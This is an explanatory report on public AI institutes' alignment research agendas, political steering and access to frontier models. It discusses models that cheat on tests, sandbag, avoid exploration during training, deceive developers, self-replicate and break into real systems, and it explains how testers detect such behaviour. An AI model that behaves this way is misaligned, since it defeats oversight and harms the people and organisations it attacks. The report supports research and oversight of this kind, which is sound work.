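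Linglong Kong's project at Amii studies models that gradually learn to cheat or drift from their original purpose while in use. Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct this through further training during use. The project is alignment research in the strictest sense because it aims to change the model. Amii (2026) calls the problem emergent misalignment, but researchers more often use that term for a narrower effect, in which training a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

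Bei Jiang, also at Amii, is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Suppose a model fails once in 4,000 episodes, roughly the rate that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training. A tester who ran 1,000 independent trials would have a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 1/4,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

The tester would need about 12,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is expensive if each trial takes an agent several hours. Other fields have ways to estimate the risk of rare events from more common ones. Engineers, for example, estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jiang wants to adapt such methods to language models. But a model's worst behaviour may differ in kind from its minor faults, in which case the minor faults would be a poor guide to it.

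Both grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them. Amii says the researchers also get specialised computing resources. Statisticians who want to run thousands of trials will probably need these as much as the money.

### China

Shanghai AI Laboratory does a wider range of safety research than most public bodies and can train its own models. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger protections and a more limited release. If it crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment.

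The laboratory applied the framework to recent Chinese and American models in a technical report the same month. It assessed seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It found that no model crossed a red line. Most models stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models crossed it. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

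The first three dangers depend mainly on what a model can help a malicious person do. Deception is an alignment question, so the report combines research on misuse and alignment, much as the UK institute does. The results predate the agents that broke into real systems in 2026, and a reassuring colour for an older model is weak evidence about those agents.

The laboratory has also tried to train a safer model. SafeWork-R1, from July 2025, is based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model that handles text and images. The researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, using separate programs to score its answers for safety, values and factual knowledge. It beat the original by an average of about 47% on safety tests, and the researchers reported no loss of general ability. These tests mostly measured how the model responded to harmful or sensitive requests, and don't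 show whether it would stay within its instructions during a long task, which is where Mythos 5 failed. Still, SafeWork-R1 is in-house research on an alignment method, which is rare among public bodies.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad, launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Its members do the research and mostly publish it under their own names, so counting only the association's publications would badly understate what Chinese public bodies produce.

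### Singapore and the joint tests

The remit of Singapore's university-based institute includes safe model design, which could cover alignment, but it is best known for leading tests with other countries on how models behave in different languages.

The institutes started with small exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, language ability and a tendency to make things up. NIST also lists two models that the American and British institutes tested together before their release.

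In early 2025, Singapore led a larger exercise in which participants from nine members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and AI graders judged the answers. The models' safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and the AI graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. A company that tests its safeguards only in English, or relies on one AI grader for all languages, could therefore miss problems.

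In the third exercise, in mid-2025, the participants moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the part on hacking. The participants were mainly interested in how to run such tests and avoided ranking the models.

Testing an agent in another language is harder than testing a chatbot in one, because the agent reads emails, opens files and uses tools as well as responding to the user's request. If those remain in English, the test doesn't resemble work in an office in Seoul or Nairobi, but if the testers translate everything, a poor translation can make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The graders also have to read the whole record of what the agent did, since it might send a customer's details to the wrong person and then give a polite final answer. The participants found that AI graders could miss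 such failures, so people still had to check the AI graders' work. In the hacking tests, settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text an agent could produce affected the results, so it is hard to compare scores from institutes that chose different settings.

Most of this work tests safeguards and capabilities. It matters for alignment because a model that follows its developer's rules only in English is not reliably aligned. The exercises have produced better ways to detect that fault but no ways to fix it. The network has since published a list of measurement practices and open questions.

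### Why so few public bodies do alignment research in-house

Japan, South Korea and France fit the same pattern. Japan's institute, for example, has published a guide to attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Australia's institute is a partial exception because it supported the debate study.

| Country | Example | Kind of work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Study of agents cheating on tests | Testing, with some evidence about alignment | Staff of the US centre |
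| United States | TrojAI | Security research close to alignment | Universities and companies; public laboratories ran the tests |
| United States | Nuclear classifier | Safeguards | The NNSA, national laboratories and Anthropic |
| Canada | Projects on drifting models and rare failures | Alignment | Academics with grants |
| China | SafeWork-R1 | Alignment | Shanghai AI Laboratory staff |
| Singapore | Tests of models and agents across languages | Testing of safeguards | Institute staff with other countries |
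| Japan | Guides to evaluation | Standards | Institute staff |
| South Korea | Part in the joint tests | Testing | Institute staff |
| France | Part in the joint tests | Testing | INESIA and its member bodies |
| Australia | Study of AI debate | Alignment | Institute and outside researchers |

Money can be only part of the explanation. Ten researchers at the top of the UK institute's pay scale would cost about £1.65 million a year including pensions, a little over a fifth of the US centre's £7.5 million. Even after paying for computing power, the centre could afford a small team. But with a team that small, a project may end if three people leave for a company or a non-profit, as several of the UK institute's researchers did in 2026.

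Some governments can also draw on good researchers outside their own institutes. A Canadian minister who wants a new method for correcting models can fund somebody at Amii, Mila or Vector, and would gain little by hiring the same person as a civil servant. This explains fairly well why the Canadian and French institutes do little alignment research in-house, but not why the American and Japanese institutes list so little, whether funded or in-house.

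The most likely reason is what governments asked these bodies to do. A minister who wants to know whether a Chinese model can help hackers can have an answer within weeks, while alignment research may take years and find nothing. The international network, which now has "measurement" and "evaluation" in its name, also encourages its members to focus on testing, since a small institute can join a shared test much more easily than it can start a research programme.

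Lack of access to the companies' models is only a partial excuse, because laboratories can study other models. The Software Engineering Institute used models small enough for a university to run in its work on probes and hidden triggers. The US centre tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the strongest open-weight models in the world, by downloading their weights and running them on its own cloud servers, so its staff could examine the models' internals.

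## Who decides what gets studied

Most governments asked their AI institutes to test models, and the institutes have mostly done that. Supporters of public laboratories think they could instead study important problems that companies and universities neglect, because they don't have to sell products or satisfy journal reviewers. Critics expect public laboratories to follow the concerns of ministers and security agencies, which change with the news and with elections.

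In 2023 the UK government promised that what is now the AI Security Institute would focus on research that academia and industry could not or did not take forward. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 lists several factors for choosing topics: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to deliver a solution. Neglect by others isn't on the list, though it may be part of the last factor. The agenda also says repeatedly that "government priorities" may inform which topics the institute adds.

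### How the alignment team finds a problem

The AI Security Institute's alignment team thinks the field chooses its problems badly, because its parts depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. For example, a theorem about a training method is of little use if nobody can run the method efficiently. According to the institute's post on the team's agenda, researchers therefore drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect others that matter more.

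The team's remedy is to sketch a safety case for a promising method and break its claims into smaller ones until each is either supported by existing evidence or exposes a gap. Each gap becomes a question that an outside specialist could answer without knowing the rest of the argument.

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies during training, would leave a gap in the safety case for debate. For example, if a debater would try a certain way of exposing lies once in every 1,000 rounds, then over 100,000 rounds of training it would try it about 100 times, win, and learn to do it regularly. But if the debater avoided the move, so that it came up only once in 10 million rounds, there would be a 99% chance that it never appeared in training. The debater's score would level off, and its developers might think it had learned everything it could.

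The next step is to find a field that already studies whether a learner ends up close to the best possible performance, and learning theory does. Its standard guarantees apply when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the learner's error has one lowest level and every downhill path leads there. A neural network's error has many separate low points, and training can settle in a poor one. The gap then becomes the mathematical question of what can be guaranteed without convexity. The team has some hope for singular learning theory, which deals with models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

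Some of the team's questions need experiments more than mathematics. A researcher could deliberately train a model to avoid exploring, then see which methods prevent this behavior. Another could have a trusted model attempt each task many times and keep the best attempt. If the best of 100 attempts is much better than a typical one, exploration evidently helps, and a suspect model's failure to improve during training needs an explanation.

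The last step is recruiting researchers. In August 2025 the Alignment Project published lists of questions for separate disciplines, including one for learning theory and one for guarantees in reinforcement learning. A learning theorist could apply for a grant after reading only the learning theory list. The team believes existing problems could keep ten times as many alignment theorists busy.

Exploration hacking remains unsolved. In a reply to a comment on the post, a member of the team wrote that working through the problem had suggested it might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought. This is modest evidence that the method does more than justify topics the researchers already liked.

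Other gaps are harder to turn into well-defined questions. Human judges may be wrong in systematic ways, so the team proposes to assume that people answer some unknown fraction of questions wrongly. If the fraction is 1%, a debate that consults people 1,000 times contains about 10 wrong answers, and nobody knows which. The rules should then require the debate to report uncertainty if reversing any 10 answers would change the conclusion. For example, a conclusion that needs 600 answers in its favour would survive 10 reversals if it had 700, but not if it had 605.

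A reader objected that if you describe human judgement in enough detail, all error is systematic. Systematic error then becomes as broad a concept as the alignment problem, and nobody can define it before applying it. The team replied that its assumption is weaker than the usual assumption that people's errors are unbiased. This is true, but somebody still has to find out whether the right figure is 1% or 20%, which can't be settled by a theorem.

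The researchers' own interests also shape the agenda. The team started with honesty partly because it is easier to define than other aspects of alignment, even though the team itself warns that tractability can sway the choice of problems. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. It says it describes some areas in more detail mainly because the institute's teams and collaborators had already worked on them, so many of the alignment questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight. There is no public sign that a minister asked for any of this, and the institute probably chose debate more because it hired Irving than because of political instruction.

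### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The institute's original remit was broad. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper set out plans to evaluate discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and effects on democracy, as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also suggested tools for finding bias in training data.

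On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

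Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition, were dealing with bias. He had also "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The request was sensible, but it was still a minister telling a research body what to test. Kyle also warned in the letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which left room for alignment research.

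Critics thought the change was larger than the minister admitted. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and society, as saying that the government appeared to be pivoting from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it saw as a sign of growing interest in using frontier AI for defence.

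The research agenda that followed in May 2025 partly supports the critics. It no longer included discrimination or tools for finding bias, and the criminal misuse team was working with the police and the security services. But the AI Security Institute kept a human influence team, which studies manipulation and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. It also started a societal resilience team to study issues such as job losses and overreliance on AI. It later published a large study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people, so some research on social harms continued after the name change.

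Alignment did well after the renaming. techUK (2025), a trade association, listed alignment and control among the agenda's three main priorities, the Alignment Project opened that July, and the AI Security Institute still listed both among its research areas in 2026. The renaming may not have caused this, since the team was already working on debate and safety cases. Still, political steering of this kind favors topics that fit the current vocabulary, and a model that escapes human control is much easier to describe as a security threat than one that treats job applicants unfairly.

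Ministers can also change an agenda by giving staff more work. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the government would publish a list of areas where it particularly wanted progress, as the first step in the institute's work on technical standards. The new money may pay for extra staff to work on the standards. If it doesn't, that work will take staff time away from research that has no deadline.

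### Three names in Washington

The American changes went further, at least on paper. In March 2025 the US AI Safety Institute's partners received a new research agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, it no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected. It also dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic material. In their place was a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", so bias stayed on the American agenda but with a different meaning.

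Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May on an early draft announcement that kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged. A few days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new mandate was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks are only examples, but the mandate doesn't mention fairness or models that escape human control.

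The switch to "Super Intelligence" in late 2026 mostly changed the vocabulary. NIST gives the centre the same six duties as in June 2025, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of ARI, which later lobbied for NIST's funding, described the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. This is largely right for capability testing, since the American and British institutes were already testing models together in 2024 and testing is still the centre's main work. The clearest change is that the centre's published assessments now concentrate on Chinese models.

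The staff have also found topics close to alignment within a mandate that never mentions it, as with the study of agents cheating on tests. More recently, NIST announced that the centre had written key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, like those Anthropic and the UK institute had in 2026. Another recent draft covers measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. That topic fits the "demonstrable risks" much more obviously.

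Old research topics sometimes return under names that don't reveal them. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had begun with more than 280 organisations, and gave it new aims such as promoting American AI. Yet one of its six task groups will look for ways to deal with misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models, and NIST is restarting an earlier group on chemical and biological security.

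| Change | What left the published remit | What it gained | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute renamed, February 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Criminal misuse | Persuasion studies continued; alignment grew |
| US partner agreement, March 2025 | Fairness, origin of content, labels for synthetic material | "Ideological bias" | Little public evidence either way |
| US centre's first renaming, June 2025 | Safety as a stated purpose | Resisting foreign regulation | Testing continued, with more on Chinese models |
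| US consortium renamed, May 2026 | Safety in the name | Innovation and adoption | Work on misinformation and on chemical and biological risks still planned |
| US centre's second renaming, late 2026 | Nothing of substance | Nothing of substance | Too early to tell |

The last American change is particularly hard to assess. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the centre had orders to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. According to ABC News, it had no permanent leader by November. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A small body in that position would struggle to defend its own research agenda.

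### How companies and academics choose

Companies choose what to study under different pressures. Customers complain about agents that ignore instructions, so those faults get attention. A team six weeks from a release will pick questions it can answer in that time. Companies also have their own safety policies, in which they typically name certain dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger protections once a model has them. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for models that could substantially help people make biological weapons. This gave the company a strong reason to develop its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter harmful prompts and answers. The UK institute tested early versions of them.

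A problem that no policy mentions can go unstudied until something goes wrong. For example, Anthropic did not measure how Mythos 5 explained away evidence until after the model had broken into real systems.

A company's leaders can still choose to study a long-term problem. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Public programmes aren't secure either, as the missing second round of the Alignment Project shows, but a company can drop a topic without explaining the decision to a parliament.

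Release dates also affect public laboratories. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the UK institute's operating model revolves around access to models before release. The staff who test these models have to adapt their methods to each new one in the limited time the company allows. A separate alignment team is partly protected from this pressure, which is a good reason to keep it separate.

Academics have more freedom in principle, but they need grants and publications. A doctoral student with four years and several papers to write will prefer a question that gives a publishable result within months. Theorems about debate suit this system fairly well, since a proof under clear assumptions is enough for a paper. Building realistic test environments, repeating another group's experiment or showing that a method fails usually earns less credit, although all three are valuable in alignment. When work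 falls between two disciplines, reviewers who understand both may also be hard to find.

Public money can change what academics choose to study. The Alignment Project received 800 applications, which suggests that many academics will consider a new subject if someone pays for it. Some applicants will just describe their existing work in the funder's terms. The project's list of specific questions makes this harder than a general call for research on "safe AI" would, although the project also accepts proposals on other questions.

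Companies have some opportunity to influence that list. The UK government says OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million. OpenAI joined after the list came out, so it can't have influenced the original questions, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers. The list includes complexity theory, which is far from commercial use, and this is some evidence that neither company steered it towards its own products.

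### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from different countries have also tried to agree on priorities. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore. They came from universities, AI companies and government institutes, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the field into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong.

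The Consensus argues that competitors can cooperate on research that gives none of them much of an advantage, such as methods for evaluating risks, just as rival aircraft makers share safety information. This may explain why the international network of institutes has concentrated on measurement, since countries can compare test methods without revealing how they train models.

The Consensus is a weak guide to choosing topics, though. It covers so much that nearly every project in this field fits somewhere, so it doesn't help a laboratory director with 20 researchers decide which topics to leave out. It also had no budget to direct anyone's work. Its three areas are more useful for showing what public laboratories already study. Most of their published work belongs in the first area. The second includes the search for training methods that make models trustworthy, and the UK institute, Shanghai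 AI Laboratory and the Canadian grant-holders are among the few public contributors to it.

### Testing the claim about neglected problems

Supporters have a reasonable case on alignment in Britain. The institute has a method for finding gaps, ministers seem not to have interfered with it, and the institute has paid people from other fields to work on those gaps. But the judgement that the community "underrates" these areas is the Alignment Project's own. Google DeepMind researchers were also working on debate, so at least one of the institute's main topics was not wholly neglected. Critics have the better case in the United States, where the centre's main outputs closely follow its mandate.

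A fair test would compare laboratories' agendas with their later work. An independent panel could take the topics in the UK agenda of May 2025 and estimate how much companies, universities and foundations had spent on each in the previous two years. Because people sometimes neglect a problem for good reasons, the panel would also rate each topic's importance before seeing the institute's results. It would then compare each topic's share of the institute's staff time with its share of outside spending. If a topic received 20% of staff time and 2% of outside spending, the institute gave it ten times as much weight as others did. Supporters would be right if much of the institute's time went to important topics that it weighted far more heavily than others did.

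The panel could use the same records to test for political steering. If staff time on bias fell sharply after February 2025 while time on topics that stayed in the remit held steady, the renaming probably changed the research. If bias work had already declined by 2024, as Hogarth's remark about security suggests it might have, the new name only described what the institute was doing. The panel could repeat the comparison for the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

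Staff hours and grant money by topic would be a much better measure of what the laboratories study than a count of papers, because the UK institute keeps some of its methods and objectives secret and the US centre publishes less than it did. The UK institute could give a parliamentary committee those totals without revealing how any secret test works.

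## Access to the most advanced models

A laboratory may be unable to answer a good question because the answer depends on something only the model's developer can provide. The UK institute's researchers suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching convenient false conclusions, but they couldn't test this properly without Anthropic's training records. Other questions require much less access, sometimes only a customer account.

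### Seven levels of access

The most basic kind of access is the public interface, through which any customer can send prompts to a released model and read its answers. Researchers need it to check whether the product people use follows instructions, because the company's internal copy may have different filters and settings.

Early access means testing a model before its release. Outsiders need it to check a new model for misbehavior while the developer can still retrain it or hold it back. Some models are never released, including the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders who wait for a release will not see them.

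Developers can also supply a version of a model with its safeguards removed. If an agent completes a hacking test without attacking outsiders, it may have no inclination to attack them, or a filter may have blocked its attempts. Testers can tell which only by switching the filter off. Doing so can be dangerous. The UK institute had such filters switched off when models acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

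Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full reasoning can show whether a model noticed a rule before breaking it, or suspected it was being tested without saying so in its answer. The UK institute did not have GPT-5's full reasoning, which weakened its sabotage tests of that model.

Permission to retrain a model helps testers detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a test of AI research. A tester trains it briefly on 50 worked solutions, and it then solves 70% of new tasks. Fifty examples could hardly have taught it so much, so it probably had the skill already. Better prompts might not reveal the skill, because a model can keep hiding it whatever the prompt. Companies have sometimes sold retraining as a service. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment,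 for example, used OpenAI's service to retrain GPT-4o on insecure code.

Access to a model's weights and activations (its internal activity as it works) matters when the model's own account may be misleading. Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly described its targets as simulated. A probe of its activations might show whether it internally represented them as real, which questioning the model could not establish.

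Companies guard most closely how they trained a model and how they use it internally. Training records can show whether a company accidentally rewarded bad behavior in the model. Internal logs can show what agents do inside the company, sometimes months before anyone outside hears of it.

| Access | Company staff | Public laboratories | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for models limited to approved customers |
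| Early access | Yes | UK institute and US centre, by agreement | Rarely |
| Safeguards removed | Yes | UK institute and US centre, for some tests | Open-weight models only |
| Full reasoning text | Yes | UK institute, for some models | Open-weight models only |
| Permission to retrain | Yes | Open-weight models; little public evidence for closed ones | Open-weight models, and some closed ones through paid services |
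| Weights and activations | Some staff | Mainly open-weight models | Open-weight models only |
| Training and internal use | Some staff | What companies choose to share; the EU and China can demand information | What companies publish |

A researcher can have some of the later levels of access without the earlier ones. A university that downloads an open-weight model can read its reasoning, study its activations and retrain it, but usually knows little about its training data. Shanghai AI Laboratory has all seven levels of access to the models it trains.

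The risk of theft is a good reason not to share weights widely, since every extra copy gives thieves another target. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, warned in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A company could reduce the risk by letting outsiders run experiments on its own machines and take away only the results.

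### Access by agreement

The UK institute and the US centre both rely on companies' consent for access to their models. The British arrangements date from 2023, and for nearly three years the institute could expect to test most important American models before release.

The US centre made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

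NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI staff can test models before and after release. By May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

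These terms would also be useful for alignment research, because the centre could study how an unreleased model tends to behave without safeguards. However, the announcement doesn't mention training records or permission to retrain. So far the centre has used its access mainly to measure capabilities. The UK institute, which does far more alignment research, had weaker access to American models for part of 2026.

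Voluntary access has advantages. A company that expects help with its problems has a reason to explain its model to the testers, and Anthropic fixed the refusals that the UK institute reported. But the company also decides which models to share and when, and it can withdraw access at any time. A company that never signs an agreement gives no access.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed this order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told several agencies to set up a new system within 60 days:

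1. The agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
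4. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. Developers therefore don't have to hand anything over, but they can't stop the NSA from designating a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that developers can't see or contest the test used for that decision (Breaking Defense, 2026).

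The agencies had finished the framework for developers by early August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped test the TrojAI detectors. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess.

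In practice the system has been less voluntary than the order suggests. In June the United States temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). By July the government was deciding which organisations could use the companies' newest models, two people told CNBC, although the White House still called participation voluntary (summarised in Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may not feel free to refuse.

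The order does little for alignment research because it concerns hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could escape designation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, towards protecting AI and infrastructure from attack.

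Thirty days is also short for some alignment questions. Catching a one-in-4,000 failure takes about 12,000 trials. If each trial took an agent 10 hours, a tester would need about 170 copies of the model running day and night for the whole month:

12,000 × 10 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 167

The NSA could probably afford this test. A small institute would have to look for more common faults or find a cheaper test.

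### The European Union's power to demand access

Unlike Britain, the EU and China have laws that let a public body insist on access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when a company's documents leave doubt about whether the company obeys the law, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious dangers from the most capable models that could spread widely. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services oblige providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

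The rules on how companies must provide this access took effect on 10 August. According to the law firm CMS, the draft rules covered source code, model weights and the computers that host a model. The Commission could therefore get more access to a model's internals than the UK institute or the US centre has publicly reported having for a closed model.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. In extreme cases, the Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market.

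The power has a large gap, though, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack seems to fall into this gap, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The gap is only partial, because companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office can ask about a company's internal tests and safeguards before demanding access.

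The Commission must also state why it wants access, and the reason has to concern compliance or systemic risk. An AI Office scientist could probably use Article 92 to investigate a suspicion that a model might escape human control, but probably not just to try out a new training method on Claude.

So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions, and it calls its technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mainly companies that were not already talking to the office informally. OpenAI also gave the Commission an incident report about the agents that had taken over a wiki site. Such reports are another advantage of having a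 law, because companies must report serious incidents without undue delay even if a regulator doesn't know to ask.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, how they had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That month, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

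The power may have had some effect even before the Commission could use it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos to a small group of mostly American companies. The Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. A spokesman then said that once the new powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it had access if it needed it (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported on 1 July that the offer had come to nothing after the American export ban. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

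The law's contribution is hard to judge. The US government had lifted the ban by then, and Anthropic had made its offer before the Commission's powers began. ENISA's access also appears to be voluntary. The ban had delayed that access, which suggests that a European law can do little while an American rule forbids the company to comply.

### The White House request of September 2026

Britain had no such law, and in September it temporarily lost some of its access. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of American organisations without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other American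 and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

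The White House said it wanted to make sure American computer systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was happening "because they're American companies" and had been the policy with every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with the institute's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or nobody had enforced it strictly.

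It isn't entirely clear which models the request affected. Mythos 5.1 is the only one the institute is known to have missed, and its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this publicly. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, also links the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company would confirm the link. The White House may have made its request before Mythos 5.1 came out, or Anthropic may have held that model back for a related reason. Nobody has published the request or its date.

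On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute without getting into trouble with the White House. Butcher says the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

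A newspaper reported the reversal 17 days after Politico's report, but the restriction itself may have lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, the news that access would resume came 40 days after the launch, and the institute had also missed any pre-launch access it would normally have had.

### A public laboratory without a frontier company at home

A British institute that tests American models needs permission from the companies and, in practice, from their government. A good relationship with Anthropic did not protect the UK institute's access once the White House objected. It also doesn't seem to matter much where a company's researchers work, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but has an American parent company.

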